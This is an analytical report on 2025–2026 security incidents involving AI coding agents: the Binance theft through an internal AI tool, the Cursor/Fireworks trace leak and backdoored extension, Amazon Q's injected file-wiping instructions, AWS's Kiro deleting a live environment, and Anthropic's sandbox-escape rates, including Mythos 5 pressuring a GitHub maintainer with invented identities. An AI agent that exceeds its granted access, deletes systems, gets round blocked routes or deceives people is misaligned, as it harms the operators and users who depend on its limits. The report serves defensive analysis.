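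A wallet's private key authorises a transfer by signing it, and Binance runs an internal service that produces these signatures. The attackers gained access to this service and used it to start transfers "outside the normal withdrawal process", in Binance's words, quoted in The Tribune's *Binance reveals fake recruitment interviews, compromised AI tool used*. They did not need to steal a key. The day after the theft, Goncalo Magalhaes of the security company Immunefi said in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that a secure key gives little protection once an attacker controls the software with permission to sign. The signing service acted as a confused deputy, like the coding agents in Kaplan's tests.

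The attackers also used the service to create a permission that outlasted their access to it. Ethereum, one of the blockchains involved, has a mechanism called EIP-7702 that lets an account delegate some of its powers to a program stored on the blockchain. The attackers used it to give their own program powers over a Binance wallet. The program could still move money after Binance suspended withdrawals, because the permission was on the blockchain and did not depend on Binance's withdrawal system.

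Binance needed a special procedure to revoke the delegation because it divides control of its keys among several parties. This prevents anyone from emptying a wallet with one stolen key, but it also meant that no single key could cancel the delegation, as Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) explains. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56 UTC, nearly four hours after the first, according to Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування*, and Binance removed the delegation at 00:10. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion. Binance also used its own money to replace 98 per cent of the affected tokens by 31 October, so that figure does not measure how much it recovered.

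### Where a check could have broken the chain

In the reachability graph below, each arrow means that an attacker who controlled one item could then control or use the next. The graph leaves out the June intrusion because, according to Binance, the attackers kept only information from it.

```
             Outside attacker
                    |
                   (1)  September
                    v
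          Engineer B's computer
                    |
                   (2)  20 October
                    v
            Internal AI tool
              |            |
             (3)          (3)
              v            v
        Engineer A's   Engineer C's
          computer       computer
              |            |
             (4)           |
              v            |
         Deployment        |
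            token          |
              |            |
              +----(5)-----+
                    |  29 October
                    v
              New container
                    |
                   (6)
                    v
             Signing service
                    |
                   (7)
                    v
               Hot wallets
```

A check is independent if it still works when the attacker controls everything earlier in the chain. The table suggests an independent check for each link. Press accounts of Binance's report do not show which of these checks, if any, the company already had.

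| Link | What Binance has disclosed | Check that could have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attacker to B's computer | B ran the assignment on a work computer | Work computers that refuse to run unapproved code |
| 2. B's computer to the AI tool | The attackers used the tool from B's computer | A fresh login with a physical key that B holds |
| 3. AI tool to the computers of A and C | The result, but not the method | Approval by each computer's owner, on a separate device |
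| 4. A's computer to the token | The token was on the computer | A new token for each deployment, issued after a colleague approves it |
| 5. Token and C's computer to a new container | The attackers used C's computer and A's credentials | Approval by an engineer whose computer the AI tool cannot reach |
| 6. Container to the signing service | Unauthorised access, with few details | A signing service that accepts requests only from reviewed software |
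| 7. Signing service to the wallets | Transfers outside the normal withdrawal process | A separate system that matches each transfer to a customer's request and limits the total |

The last check would have been the most valuable, because it doesn't depend on how the attackers reached the signing service. It would need separate rules for Binance's legitimate transfers between its own wallets, and would also have to block new delegations, which allow transfers later without another signature from the service.

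Link 5 shows why a second person's approval is not always independent. By 29 October the attackers controlled the computers of two wallet engineers. If Binance had required a second engineer to approve each deployment, and that engineer had been C, the attackers might have approved their own request.

Binance restricted direct wallet access to a limited number of engineers, according to a person familiar with the incident quoted in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Such a restriction gives much less protection if an attacker who controls another employee's computer can use an internal tool to take over an engineer's. When a company lists who can reach a sensitive system, it therefore needs to include everyone whose computer or tools could be used to take over an authorised person's computer.

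### The deployment token after June

Binance says it replaced all the credentials related to the June intrusion, yet in October the attackers found a working deployment token on A's computer. None of the published accounts explains why it was there.

Binance may have issued the token after June because A's job required one. If so, the June response may have worked as intended, since it cancelled the credentials that the attackers could have stolen at the time. Or Binance may have missed the token in June, much as Cline revoked the wrong one in February, and A may have copied it to the new computer. The first explanation is simpler, because Binance had replaced the device and the attackers found the token only after they returned in October.

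Either way, replacing a credential does not reduce what the new one can do. After June, Binance knew that someone had targeted an engineer on the wallet team and had learned the names of others. It could then have narrowed the team's deployment rights or kept such tokens off laptops, but the accounts do not show whether it considered either step. A short token lifetime would have helped only partly, because the attackers controlled A's computer for nine days before the theft and could have waited for A to request a new token.

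### What the AI tool contributed

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques and, as quoted in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), describes a step on 20 October as a "springboard". Press accounts add details that Binance's wording does not support. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the tool, while Gândul's *Culisele jafului cripto de 6,3 miliarde $* (2026) says the attackers exploited access to it through B's computer. ITPro and The National also say the attackers took over the engineers' wallets, whereas other accounts of the report refer to their computers. According to Mynavi News, the initial report does not explain which function of the tool the attackers abused, and Điện tử và Ứng dụng's *Binance công bố điều tra sơ bộ* (2026) points out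 that it does not conclude that AI carried out the transfers.

Several mechanisms would fit the public facts. The tool may have had a software flaw, or it may have given B ordinary permissions that extended to other people's machines. The attackers may also have planted something in the tool that A's and C's computers then ran, or used prompt injection against an agent. The right remedy depends on which happened. A patch would fix a software flaw, but not permissions that were too broad from the start.

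Binance's co-chief executive Yi He said on 28 November that Binance had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI. This makes excessive access a more plausible cause. But EconoTimes reports that the change was to employees' access to sensitive information, and does not connect it to the tool or to the events of 20 October.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, published in November 2026, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element of the attack. The attack also involved a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, none of which required an AI model. Segal adds that security experts have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI but have paid little attention to what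 hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

Segal is right that the public account describes no use of AI by the attackers, and right to direct attention to tools inside the company. The claim about novelty is less certain. Segal's list omits the blockchain delegation, which Binance counted among the attackers' more advanced techniques. It is also unclear whether the tool's AI features mattered. If it could simply run commands on employees' computers, the attackers may have used it as they would ordinary remote-management software. The weakness would then be familiar, though companies would still have reason to worry because AI tools often need broad access to be useful.

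In The Block's *CZ calls for crypto security alliance as AI-driven attacks accelerate* (2026), Binance co-founder Changpeng Zhao argues that AI is making attacks faster and that companies need more AI to defend themselves. That may be good general advice, but every new defensive tool with access to employees' machines also adds a node to the graph, and the company must restrict it in the same way.

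### What Binance changed

Binance rebuilt the affected wallet system in a new environment, along with the AI tool and its access controls. It replaced the affected devices, cancelled the engineers' credentials and tokens, and scanned all employee devices. It also says it has tightened controls on devices, strengthened risk controls on its wallet services and expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. Yi He has since promised to limit employees to the information their jobs require.

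These measures address most of the chain, but Binance is keeping some of them private and has described the others only in outline. For instance, cancelling A's token closes the route the attackers took, but engineers may still be allowed to keep deployment tokens on their laptops. The new wallet controls could include the kind of check suggested for link 7, or they could be much weaker. The outside audits will be more useful if they test whether someone with full control of one engineer's computer can still reach the signing service.

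Segal recommends two cheaper measures against the fake interview. Employees should run unfamiliar code only in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. This works even if they notice nothing suspicious, provided the virtual machine holds no credentials and cannot reach the company's network. Companies should also promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports having run such code while looking for another job. Segal has no information that B delayed a report, but an employee in that position has an obvious reason to stay quiet. An early report could have helped Binance, because the attackers did not use B's computer to reach A and C until 20 October, weeks after the fake recruiter first made contact.

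## The Cursor breach, from a supplier's leaked key to developers' machines

On 29 October 2026, the day of the Binance theft, an attacker put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the marketplace that Cursor runs for its code editor. Cursor, which SpaceX owns, also makes a coding agent, and the attack depended on old records of that agent's work. The attack began at Fireworks AI, which trains and runs AI models for Cursor and other businesses.

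Most public information about the breach comes from Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, posted on 13 November. The macOS security company Phorion also examined the extension, so Cursor is not the only source for that part of the account.

### From a storage key to an extension

Cursor had issued Fireworks a key to a storage bucket, an online folder for sharing data between the two companies. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy data from the bucket. The bucket held traces, step-by-step records of coding agent sessions, mostly from 2025. The traces came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, and Cursor had permission to train models on these records. A few contained unredacted credentials.

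The attacker used those credentials to get into some of Cursor's business software. It held archived source code, customer support e-mails, usage figures, summaries of some agent conversations and more credentials, which users had sent to the support team. Cursor does not explain why credentials from coding sessions worked on its own tools. Most likely, Cursor's staff use Cursor too, and some of the traces recorded their work.

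The stolen internal data also included a credential that could write to the marketplace's cache, which holds the copies of extensions that Cursor sends to users' editors. Cursor gets these extensions from the public Open VSX store. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reported that the malicious package was on Open VSX, but Cursor later concluded that it had never been there. The attacker had altered only Cursor's copies, so a developer who checked the original would have found nothing wrong. The tampered extension was live from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

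Cursor's monitoring detected unauthorised activity, and the company began revoking credentials. Its account of the breach mentions this before the extension's release but gives no date. If the account is chronological, the attacker published the extension with a credential that Cursor had not yet revoked.

### What the extension did and how far the attacker got

The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added the attacker's key to the keys the machine accepts for remote login over SSH. It then opened a connection to the attacker's server and set itself to restart after a reboot. It also sent the attacker the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords, tokens or cloud credentials. The values stayed on the machine, but Calum Hall, Phorion's chief executive, told Help Net Security that the names showed the attacker which machines to go after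 first. The attacker was apparently preparing to move from developers' computers to their employers' cloud accounts.

A programming mistake reduced the damage. The planted key works only if the machine's SSH service is on, and on Macs a faulty check often made the malware skip the step that would have turned it on. Cursor said this step also needs administrator rights, which the extension lacks on most Mac and Windows machines. Neither obstacle protected developers who already had remote login enabled. Cursor also warned that uninstalling the extension may not remove the planted key or the startup entry.

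At most 5,000 users received the malicious build. Cursor says the stolen traces came from fewer than 0.05 per cent of users, and less than 0.01 per cent of customers had API credentials exposed. It does not give the totals, but if it had a million customers, the second figure would mean fewer than 100. That small percentage is good news for customers, but it does not measure the danger to Cursor, because the attacker needed only a few working credentials to get into its business software.

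The attacker did not reach Cursor's production systems, its customers' code repositories, live requests to its models, or the prompts and code of people in Privacy Mode. They also could not tamper with the Cursor editor, because Cursor releases it from a separate code hosting system that the attacker never entered, and no release signing keys leaked. That separation did not extend to the marketplace. An extension can run code on the same computers as the editor, so the marketplace cache needed equally strong protection.

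### Why session records hold secrets

A coding agent's session record contains the conversation, the files the agent has opened and the output of its commands. The model keeps nothing in memory between calls, so the harness resends this text at each step. If the agent opens a configuration file that contains a database password, or runs a program that prints its settings when it fails, the password enters the record. Users add more secrets when they paste in a key to get something working. If the vendor keeps the record for debugging or training, these secrets remain in it after the session ends.

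Security teams collect similar material. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes an Uber tool that monitors the company's AI agents by capturing their prompts, reasoning traces, tool calls and MCP activity. Such records may contain secrets, so a company that collects them has to protect them too.

Redaction helps, but it is unreliable. Software can easily find keys with a fixed format, as many cloud keys have, but an ordinary password in a log looks like any other word. Short expiry times are more dependable. If the credentials in Cursor's traces had been valid for only a few hours, records from 2025 would have been of little use to a thief in October 2026.

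Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) advises developers not to paste secrets into coding sessions or support tickets. Following this advice would have kept some credentials out of Cursor's records, but not those that an agent finds in files and logs.

Nothing suggests the attacker changed any files in the bucket, which was set to read-only. But anyone who can read a credential can usually use it. One set of credentials led to software that held others, and one of those gave permission to write to the marketplace. When a company estimates its blast radius (the harm still possible after counting its controls), it should assume that anyone who can read its agents' traces can do whatever the live credentials in them allow.

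### Other customers of the same supplier

Fireworks suffered two breaches in October and discovered the first on the 6th. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), an intruder had used internal credentials to read environment variables belonging to a limited number of customer accounts. The second breach began on 23 October with an attack on a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruder reached the machines through that company the next day and ran an unauthorised program. Cursor has not said which breach exposed its key.

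Uber and the workplace software company Notion also lost data. Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers that thieves took personal details such as driving licence numbers, according to Inc. Russia. Engadget's *Uber drivers' information stolen in a third-party hack* reports that the notices date the hack to 9 October. That is three days after Fireworks discovered the first breach. Notion lost transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant from fewer than 1 per cent of its workspaces. Most of the transcripts cannot be traced to an account, according to Arghire's *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (2026).

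The Notion transcripts left out tool output, so they contained less than a coding agent's traces would. They still had everything users had typed, including any passwords or keys, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* (2026).

Notion's experience also shows how late a supplier's warning can arrive. Fireworks noticed the second intrusion on 24 October but did not alert Notion until the evening of 2 November, after the tampered Cursor extension had appeared and disappeared. Fireworks at first believed the intruder had seen only synthetic test data. Notion cut its connection and deleted its files from Fireworks on the morning of 3 November. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might be involved, and two days later it confirmed which ones. Notion was right to act on the first message, even though it was reassuring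 and the intruder already had the data.

Fireworks blames a financially motivated criminal group that, according to Engadget, sells stolen tokens for AI models. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) describes Fireworks as a popular start-up. It has more than 10,000 customers, so attackers can profit from many of them through one successful attack. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers that reported security incidents between October and early November. It found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame a single group.

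### The OpenCode Console breach

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that works with many companies' models. Its makers also offer Console, an online service where a team can store the keys to its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google accounts. Console uses the keys on the team's behalf, so individual developers never see them. This sensibly keeps copies off dozens of laptops, but it puts many companies' keys in one place.

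On the night of 16 October 2026, an intruder got into an older system that OpenCode was shutting down. The next day, OpenCode told the 1.4 per cent of Console users affected that the intruder might have their keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). The coding agent was not affected, because keys stored only on a user's computer never reach OpenCode. The company has not disclosed how the intruder got in.

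Some users learned of the theft from their model providers' spending alerts. Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées* relays reports of charges of about $450, $700 and $1,700. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they thought the intruder had, and OpenAI returned the credits its customers had lost, according to UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users*.

OpenCode linked the breach to "a large scale distillation attack", which means training one AI model on the answers of another and requires many requests. In a post reproduced in Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected to calling the theft of keys distillation. Nobody has shown what the thieves used the models for, and resale is at least as plausible as distillation. Google's researchers found underground services that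 collect stolen access and sell it by subscription, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). One service charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of leading models. A supplier to that service used a victim's access to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, costing nearly a million dollars.

Wiz followed two keys stolen through other platforms and found that the thieves tested each with a single request within 30 minutes. Heavy use of one key began only on the fourth day, with about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The other key was restricted, but a week after the theft it still received about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, more than a million of them successful. A company that is warned promptly and replaces its keys that day may therefore avoid most of the cost. OpenCode's users had less time, because their charges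 started the same night.

Replacing a key means cancelling it with the provider that issued it. Deleting it from Console leaves it working, as Clubic points out. The security company Safeguard advises users to test the old key afterwards to confirm that the provider rejects it, a check that Cline now requires of its staff.

### The Amazon Q release of July 2025

Fifteen months before the Cursor breach, Amazon shipped an attacker's code to its customers. The code was in the VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, the company's coding assistant. The extension's source code is public on GitHub, and an outsider gained the ability to change it. Amazon released the altered extension as version 1.84.0 on 17 July 2025. The added code was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line agent on the user's machine, with approval prompts turned off, and instruct it to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

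The extension had nearly a million installations, though this total doesn't show how many people received that version. Amazon said a syntax error had kept the added code from calling the agent, and that the incident had changed nothing in customers' environments. Some press reports said the intruder had deliberately broken the code, as a warning about Amazon's security. On either account, customers escaped harm because the attacker's code did not work, and no Amazon safeguard had stopped it.

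Amazon traced the intrusion to a GitHub token with excessive permissions in the configuration of CodeBuild, its service for building software. In a separate bulletin, it described how a stranger could extract such a token by proposing a code change that triggers an automatic build. The build machine holds the token in memory during the build, and the proposed code can read it there. If the token has write access, the stranger can then add code to the project directly.

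Weak credential handling, not AI, let the attacker in, and the same token would have let them insert an ordinary program that deletes files. The AI agent mattered more for what could have happened next, because the attacker could describe the goal in plain English and leave the agent to find the user's files and cloud accounts. A scanner that looks for known malicious code might miss these instructions.

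The same view fits the Cursor breach less well. Although the backdoor in the extension was conventional and the attacker used Claude Code's name as bait, the attacker got that far because a coding agent's records contained credentials, and Cursor had shared those records with another company to develop AI models.

### What a buyer could have asked

A company considering any of these products could have asked about the weakness beforehand. Cursor, a customer of Fireworks, was also a buyer.

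| Supplier | Question before adoption | What a full answer would have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Which companies can read our session records, and how do you remove credentials first? | Fireworks could read traces that still contained credentials |
| Cursor | Who can change an extension after its publisher releases it? | Anyone with a certain internal credential could replace copies in the cache |
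| Fireworks | Which of your machines can reach customers' data, and who hosts them? | Development machines at an outside cloud company offered a way in |
| Fireworks | How soon after detecting an intrusion will you tell us? | Notion waited nine days or more |
| OpenCode | Which systems can read our keys, including those you plan to retire? | A legacy system still had access to working keys |
| Amazon | Can a stranger's proposed change run in a build that holds a token with write access? | The build configuration held a token with excessive permissions |

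Some of this information was already public in May 2025, when Cursor's security page named Fireworks as the host of its custom models. Willison (2025) noted at the time that, by Cursor's own figures, half of its users had Privacy Mode on, and that Cursor avoided storing those users' raw code for longer than a single request. A buyer who read the page would have known which supplier to ask about and which setting to require for all staff.

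A supplier can answer a questionnaire honestly and still be wrong. Cursor might have replied that it redacted credentials, without knowing that it had missed some. Buyers can instead test the redaction during a trial by putting a fake password in a file, having the agent read it, and asking the supplier to produce everything it stored from the session. If the stored data includes the password, the redaction does not work well enough.

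It is also worth asking where a key can be used. After the breach, Cursor tightened its network rules where possible so that a stolen credential would not work outside its intended location. A thief could still use the key from the supplier's own machines, which the Fireworks intruder had reached on 24 October. Cursor could have limited the loss further by giving Fireworks only the traces it needed at the time and deleting them afterwards.

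Buyers can also take some precautions that don't rely on the supplier's honesty or skill. In Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026), Seemant Sehgal of the security company BreachLock recommends a separate key for each project and a spending cap set with the model provider. The cap would limit the bill even if a service like Console leaked the key without noticing. An alert alone protects less, because Google's researchers saw thieves test keys with requests too small to trigger one.

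A company can wait a day or two before installing new versions of extensions. Cursor removed the tampered extension after about 11 hours and Cline replaced its unauthorised release after eight, so a short delay could have kept both off employees' machines. The delay has to start when the company first sees the exact file. If it starts on the official release date, an attacker can get past it by replacing an older version in a cache.

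## Agents that exceed their task without an attacker

An agent with more access than its task needs can do damage even when nobody is attacking. In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, broke down in mainland China after engineers let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. The Financial Times reported the disruption in February 2026, and Amazon confirmed it but blamed an employee's permissions rather than the agent.

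### What happened at AWS

The newspaper relied mainly on four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, they said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the live system it was working on. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon replied publicly that the event had affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and no customer contacted the company about the interruption. Amazon traced the fault to a "misconfigured role". An AWS role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on.

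Kiro was using an engineer's permissions. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same access. Amazon told the newspaper that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected", so the access was already too wide before Kiro received it. AWS would normally require a second person to approve such a change, but the engineers were able to go ahead without that approval. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use, and has given staff more training.

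| Question | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the interruption? | Kiro's plan to delete and rebuild the environment | A misconfigured role |
| How serious was it? | It lasted 13 hours | "Extremely limited"; its public reply gives no duration |
| Did a person control the agent? | Engineers let it work without intervention | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
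| Was there a second outage? | Yes, involving Amazon Q Developer | Not at AWS |

Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", though a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in a different part of Amazon.

### AI error or user error

Amazon argues, correctly, that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same outage with the same role. It called the involvement of AI a coincidence. It also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it has not published figures that would let outsiders check this.

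Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error but points out that a person didn't. This is a fair objection, because excessive permissions can go unused for years. Few engineers would repair a live system by deleting it, so a role that allows deletion may cause no trouble while only people hold it. If agents are more likely to choose drastic repairs, the same role becomes more dangerous when an agent receives it. Nobody has published a comparison of engineers and agents that would settle whether they are. A company can still review its engineers' existing permissions before agents inherit them.

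Amazon's statement also did not confirm or deny that Kiro had deleted a production environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted. Kiro's default setting does not rule out the reports that it worked unsupervised. Either someone had changed the setting or an engineer approved the plan, and Amazon has not said which. Any approval would have come from the people who had asked for the repair, so it would not have replaced an independent review.

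Amazon's explanation, "user error", describes only part of the failure. The user was an AWS employee, according to a company statement quoted in PC Gamer's *'The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention'*, and AWS was responsible for a system in which one employee's role could be so broad and nobody else had to approve its use. The Decoder finds it awkward for Amazon's explanation that the safeguards came only after the incident, but that argument is weak because peer review is a sensible response to human mistakes too.

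The same fixes apply under both explanations. A role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the deletion, and review by a second engineer would have given that person a chance to reject the plan. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally be unable to run commands in production, with or without AI.

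Pressure to use the tools may make such discipline harder to keep. According to Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, AWS reportedly wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. TechTarget cites a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers in which 96 per cent did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it. SonarSource sells a code scanner, and the survey asked about reviewing code, not about approving an agent's actions on a live system.

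Replit, which runs an online service for building software with AI, had similar trouble before AWS did. In July 2025 its agent deleted a customer's database.

### When a person carries out the agent's mistake

Amazon's retail website also had outages in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times' count of four serious incidents in one week. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI, and that in this case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS.

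How much AI contributed to these outages is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC found that someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the outages. The public evidence does not show whether the deletion corrected a mistake or hid an embarrassment.

By Amazon's account, restricting the AI tool's permissions would not have prevented the outage, because the engineer used their own access to act on the tool's bad advice. Amazon conceded that its systems had let the error have a "broader impact than it should have". A company estimating the blast radius of an agent that only gives advice should therefore include what the people who follow that advice can change.

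### Production passwords in ten sessions

Excess access can also expose secrets without breaking anything. In November 2026 the security company NordLayer reported two incidents that its AI Scout product had found. NordLayer sells this monitoring, so it has an interest in alarming examples, and two selected cases don't show how common the problem is. They are still useful because they involve ordinary mistakes.

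TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes the first case. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions told the assistant to get an access token for GitLab, where the company kept its code, from a configuration file. The file also held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

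The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks. Each time, the harness sent the contents to an outside AI service. Later, when working in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, the assistant instead printed all of the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It then told the engineer that it had leaked secrets into the session's output and recommended replacing them.

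TechRadar reports no misuse of these passwords, but they were now open to the kind of theft that Cursor suffered.

The assistant was following the project's instructions when it opened the file, so the company had in effect authorised that exposure by storing several unnecessary passwords beside the one necessary token. But the assistant went further than anyone had asked when it printed every environment variable. A separate file containing only a GitLab token, with permission only to read the code under review, would have prevented the first problem. Preventing the second would also have required a computer with no production passwords in its environment variables.

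Vakaris Noreika, a cybersecurity expert at NordLayer, blames the limits of the technology, saying that agents do not retain rules between sessions and sometimes break rules they have been given. That agents sometimes break rules is a good reason not to rely on written ones. Forgetting between sessions explains this incident less well, because the project's instructions did persist and sent the assistant back to the same file. Correcting that instruction on the first day could have prevented most of the later readings.

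The assistant's warning was helpful, but the company could not have relied on it. It came after the harness had sent the passwords, so it could only prompt someone to replace them, and TechRadar mentions no warnings from the earlier sessions.

### A new token for a blocked connection

In the second incident, an employee wanted an assistant to find information in Confluence, the company's internal documentation system. The assistant's official MCP connection to Confluence appeared to block access to the relevant pages. The employee asked whether creating an API token, a credential that lets software use a service directly, would provide access instead. The assistant confirmed that it worked.

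The employee, not the assistant, therefore proposed the way round the restriction. TechRadar's introduction overstates the assistant's role when it says that agents "got around corporate protections". The assistant helped without treating the blocked connection as a decision by the company. The employee may not have recognised it as one either, because a deliberate restriction and a broken connection can look the same to someone trying to work.

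The company had restricted one route to the documents but left another open. Confluence tokens usually carry the access of the person who creates them. If this one did, the assistant could read everything the employee could, not just what the security team had chosen for it. The restriction would have worked if Confluence had blocked employees without an approved use from creating new tokens.

NordLayer, whose product tracks which resources agents use, recommends that companies do this tracking. It also recommends storing valuable passwords in secure vaults and giving employees an approved way to reach what they need. The last suggestion is cheap and deals with the cause, since an employee with a working connection has little reason to create a token.

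### How often models go outside their access

Anthropic has measured how often its models get past a restriction when no attacker is involved. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the tasks were impossible without leaving it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files that Anthropic had placed outside the sandbox: 3.1 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.2, 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5, 5.1 per cent for Sonnet 5.5, 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

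The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is large enough to show a real improvement. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by about four scenarios, which is too few to rank them. A company should reassess its agent when the model changes, since consecutive versions of Mythos differed by a factor of nearly seven.

The circumstances of a test affect the result as much as the choice of model does. The table lists the sandbox result alongside several other rates from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards.

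| Where Anthropic looked at Mythos 5.1 | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened sandbox | Use of credentials or files placed outside | 21% of scenarios |
| All training environments | Searching for or using credentials the model should not have, including abandoned attempts | 0.43% of episodes |
| Older training environments only | The same | No cases |
| Monitored use inside Anthropic | Working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting subagents with checks disabled | Under 0.01% of completions |

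These rows measure related behaviours in different units, so they cannot be averaged, and any one of them would be misleading alone. Even the lowest rate, just under 0.01 per cent, would mean almost ten cases a day at a large company whose agents generated 100,000 completions daily. That rate includes only the cases that Anthropic's monitoring detected.

In the internal cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task and sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. Anthropic found no sign of an independent goal. In its simulated audits, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass a required approval, but it probed the limits of its access without a reason slightly less often. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model is overeager rather than seeking control.

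Training can encourage agents to exceed their task. Anthropic found that some of its computer-use exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and that related cheating had spread to exercises outside the training set. It removed the faulty exercises from future training runs.

Anthropic's own tests have also missed problems. An outside partner caught Fable 5.1 using a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment, then found that Fable 5 had used the same flaw. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. It says its simulated audits don't adequately cover some areas, including impossible tasks, very long sessions and work with several agents. Companies increasingly use coding agents for long sessions and multi-agent work.

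Rates can be much higher when a test starts close to the misconduct. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack did not succeed. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic later replayed the session from a chosen point, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The original test ran without the safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases. The 83 per cent rate applies only after a failing task has reached that point, and most tasks never do.

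### What a rate of 3.1 per cent means for a company

It does not mean that an agent running Mythos 5.2 will misuse credentials in three of every hundred tasks. Most of Anthropic's scenarios forced a choice between failing and leaving the sandbox, whereas an ordinary request to fix a bug usually has a permitted solution. A rough estimate for a company needs four quantities:

harmful events = N × b × r × h

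Here N is the number of tasks, b is the share of tasks in which the agent meets a restriction it could get around, r is the share of those tasks in which it gets around the restriction, and h is the share of these workarounds that cause harm. Anthropic's test mainly provides evidence about r.

Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a month and 1 per cent of them, or 100, run into such a restriction, a figure chosen only for illustration. At the measured rates, Mythos 5.2 would go outside its access about three times a month and Mythos 5 about 39 times. If the company cut b to 0.1 per cent by giving its agents approved routes to what they legitimately need, Mythos 5 would go outside its access about four times a month. The company can estimate b by counting refused actions in its agents' logs, and can reduce h by keeping powerful credentials off the machines where agents run.

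The measured r of 3.1 per cent may not carry over to real work. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, flagged possible tests more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If the model is more careful when it detects a possible test, the measured figure is too low. A different model may also do some of the work. When the safeguards on Fable 5.2, the version open to everyone, block a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Help Net Security gives no sandbox figure for Opus 4.8.

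A low rate in the sandbox test would also have done little to prevent the AWS outage. The test counts a model as exceeding its access when it uses something placed out of bounds, but Kiro's role permitted the changes it made. The NordLayer assistant likewise read its configuration file following the project's instructions, so a model that never left its sandbox could have done the same in both cases.

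## What six cyber security agencies ask for before adoption

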